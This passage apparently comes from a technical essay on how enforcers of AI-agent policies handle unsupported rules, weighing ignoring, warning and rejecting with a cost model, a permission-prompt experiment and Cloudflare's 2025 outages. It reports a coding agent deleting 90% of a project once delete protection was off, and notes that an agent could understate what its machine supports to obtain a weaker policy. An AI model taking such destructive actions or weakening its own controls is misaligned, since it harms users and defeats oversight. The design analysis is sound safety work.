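An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer than emails from strangers to the situation of a developer who sees a warning on their own screen. Paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its commands, and at one point the researchers replaced the text of a request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

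Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Developers also seem to pay more attention to requests that are rarer and easier to judge. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A single message that names a lost restriction might therefore be far more effective than the 13.6% figure suggests, though this advantage may fade once the message has appeared at every startup for a month.

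### A cost model

Suppose, using invented figures, that something going wrong would cause a loss of *L* = 200,000 dollars, and that the chance of that loss is *p* = 4% if the enforcer drops the rule. A warning costs *w* = 200 dollars, and the chance that somebody acts on it in time is *d* = 60%. Refusing costs *C* = 3,000 dollars.

| Response | Expected cost | With these figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | *pL* | 8,000 |
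| Warn | (1 − *d*)*pL* + *w* | 3,400 |
| Reject | *C* | 3,000 |

Rejecting costs slightly less than warning, but warning becomes the lowest-cost response once *d* exceeds 65%. Few of the emails above would come close to that. At the 13.6% from the permission experiment, warning costs about 7,100. If nobody reads the warning, it costs 8,200, which is more than saying nothing.

The best response depends as much on the size of the loss as on the warnings. If the loss were 20,000 instead of 200,000, ignoring the rule would cost 800, warning 520 and rejecting still 3,000, so stopping work over such a rule would not be worthwhile.

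The model also estimates the loss from false assurance. Suppose the company with the email-reading agent would have kept its employee's review if it had known that the network policy had no effect, and that the review would have held *p* to 1%. The expected loss would then be 2,000, so the other 6,000 comes from the company's mistaken belief. A company that deletes a rule its enforcer can't apply, and knows what it has lost, avoids most of the damage even though the software gives it no more protection.

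These sums assume that somebody repairs the rule after a refusal. They also leave out that, as with name constraints, a provider bears the burden of a refusal while somebody else bears the harm from an ignored rule. Providers can therefore favour ignoring rules even where rejecting them would do less harm overall.

### When one bad file stops every machine

Suppose 200 machines read the same faulty file. If each guards its own data, the losses from ignoring the fault and from rejecting the file both rise 200-fold, so the comparison hardly changes. If they all guard one customer database, the loss from ignoring the fault is capped at 200,000 because thieves can steal the database only once, but rejecting the file still stops all 200 machines.

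| Response | One machine | 200 machines, separate data | 200 machines, one database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 8,000 | 1,600,000 | 200,000 |
| Warn once | 3,400 | 640,200 | 80,200 |
| Reject everywhere | 3,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Reject on two test machines | – | 6,000 | 6,000 |

With a shared database, the company loses three times as much if every machine rejects the file as it would from the theft. In practice the gap may be wider, because a company can usually cover for one stopped machine but not for all of them. In the last row, the company avoids stopping every machine by sending the file to two of them first. Those two reject it, and the author corrects it while the other 198 keep working.

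Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage of this kind on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its software scores how likely visitors are to be bots, using a file that lists about 60 traits. The software could handle at most 200 traits. A database change filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it over that limit, and the file went out to the whole network. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles requests, crashed when it read the file. Visitors to customers' sites got error pages, and most traffic did not recover for about three hours.

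The older proxy kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real people, while the rest noticed nothing. Continuing with a faulty file can also shut people out, depending on how other rules use the result.

The outage is strong evidence of the harm that stopping a fleet causes, but weaker evidence against rejecting bad files. Cloudflare's programmers had assumed that the file would always fit and had written nothing to handle the error, so no one had decided that an oversized file should take websites offline. If the proxy had rejected the file and kept the previous one, customers would probably have noticed very little.

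A second outage followed on 5 December. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were strengthening a protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability and released that change gradually. They then switched off an internal testing tool through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This second change triggered an old bug, which caused errors in about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves for about 25 minutes.

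By spring 2026 Cloudflare had begun releasing most new configuration files in stages, with monitoring software that reverses a release if it causes errors. If a program can't read a file, it keeps using the last good one, a behavior Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no earlier file, it fails open or closed, as engineers decided in advance for that product, and the bot scorer fails open.

Keeping the last good file works for a list of traits that was correct a few minutes ago, but it works less well for a policy whose new version adds a restriction. If a company bans its agents from deleting customer records and every machine keeps last week's policy without reporting it, the agents can still delete records while the policy's author believes they can't. The release system has to notify the author that the new policy isn't in force.

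Monitoring for errors during a staged release will catch a policy that machines reject, because they stop working. If machines ignore a restriction instead, error rates stay flat and the release goes ahead, so a staged release also needs to test whether machines enforce the restriction.

### People who switch protection off

A refusal can lead people to remove the enforcer. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a developer turned off an agent's delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left accessible files unprotected contributed to the incidents in 41 reports. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. Such reports can't show how common the behaviour is, but Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission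 checks. Some of those users were surely avoiding routine prompts and had never had a policy rejected.

The cost model can include the chance, *q*, that a refusal makes somebody switch the enforcer off. Suppose switching it off raises the chance of the loss to 10%. Rejecting then costs 3,000 + 20,000*q*. Warning is cheaper once *q* passes 2%, and even ignoring the rule is cheaper once *q* passes 25%. A strict default can therefore leave people less safe if it leads a modest share of them to switch off the enforcer, because that removes all the other rules too.

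The enforcer can limit its refusal to the affected capability. If it can't read a rule about outside connections, it can block those connections and let the agent keep editing files. If that cuts the cost of refusing from 3,000 to 300, the developer has much less reason to disable anything. This works only if the enforcer can tell what the rule was about.

The internet provider's quarantine suggests another compromise, because customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form that asked what they had done about the problem. Many could have submitted the form without doing anything, yet 87% no longer appeared in later scans. The provider withdrew this option after a customer had been quarantined twice in one month. Çetin and colleagues also report that about 11% of notified customers complained about the disruption, 16% were unwilling to change how they used their device, and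 the provider could quarantine only 100 people at a time.

An enforcer can also limit the loss instead of preventing it. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without it (99%), and users had to step in less often. Holding back changes protects against deleted files but can't undo the leak of a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

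### Blocked upgrades and deliberate refusals

Strict enforcers can hold back new safeguards. If older enforcers reject any policy with an unfamiliar rule, an administrator has to upgrade all of them before adding the rule to a shared policy, and may decide to leave it out. Capability negotiation avoids this by having each enforcer report the rules it supports, so that the administrator's software can send it a policy that uses only those rules.

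Negotiation needs a required minimum, or the enforcer could ignore any rule it doesn't support. Let *M* be the set of rules that the author considers essential and *S* the set that the enforcer supports. The machine should start the agent only if *M* ⊆ *S*. If the author puts every rule in *M*, any unsupported rule will stop the agent from starting, while an empty *M* lets it start even if the machine supports none of the rules. The machine's report of *S* also has to come from a part of the system that the agent can't alter, because an agent or an intruder could otherwise get a weaker policy by understating what the machine supports.

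Attackers can exploit refusals too, and the damage depends on whom the refusal stops. A filter that rejects an oversized file denies service only to the sender, but an attacker who corrupts a policy that every machine downloads may stop the whole fleet. That risk is a good reason to sign policies and keep the last good copy.

Rejecting unknown names still helps against an intruder who can edit the policy. If machines ignore unknown names, the intruder can disable a restriction by changing one letter of its name, and an employee who finds the edit may take it for a typo. If machines reject unknown names, the same edit sets off an alarm. The intruder could delete the line instead, so the company also needs a record of who changed the file.

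### Checking what is in force

A strict check before deployment is the easiest way to catch typos, since *C* may be a minute's work. The check has to use the same version of the rules as the machines that will apply them.

After deployment, each enforcer can report its effective policy. A program compares that report with the written policy and sends any difference to both the rule's author and the agent's user. The report has to come from the component that enforces the policy, unlike Kubernetes's list of stored policies, which comes from the server.

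A test action, such as the trial connection from a Kubernetes pod, does not rely on any component's description of itself. Software can repeat the test automatically for the agent that reads customers' emails. If the forbidden connection succeeds, the software can stop the agent and alert the author.

Suppose the 4% chance of loss in the cost model covers a year and every hour is equally risky. A gap that is found by an hourly test and closed within the hour has an expected loss of less than $1, compared with $8,000 for a gap that lasts all year. Stopping the agent still costs $3,000, so the test mainly gives the company a chance to reject a rule that its software had accepted. Each test checks only the address it tries to reach, and a policy that forbids several kinds of action needs a test for each.
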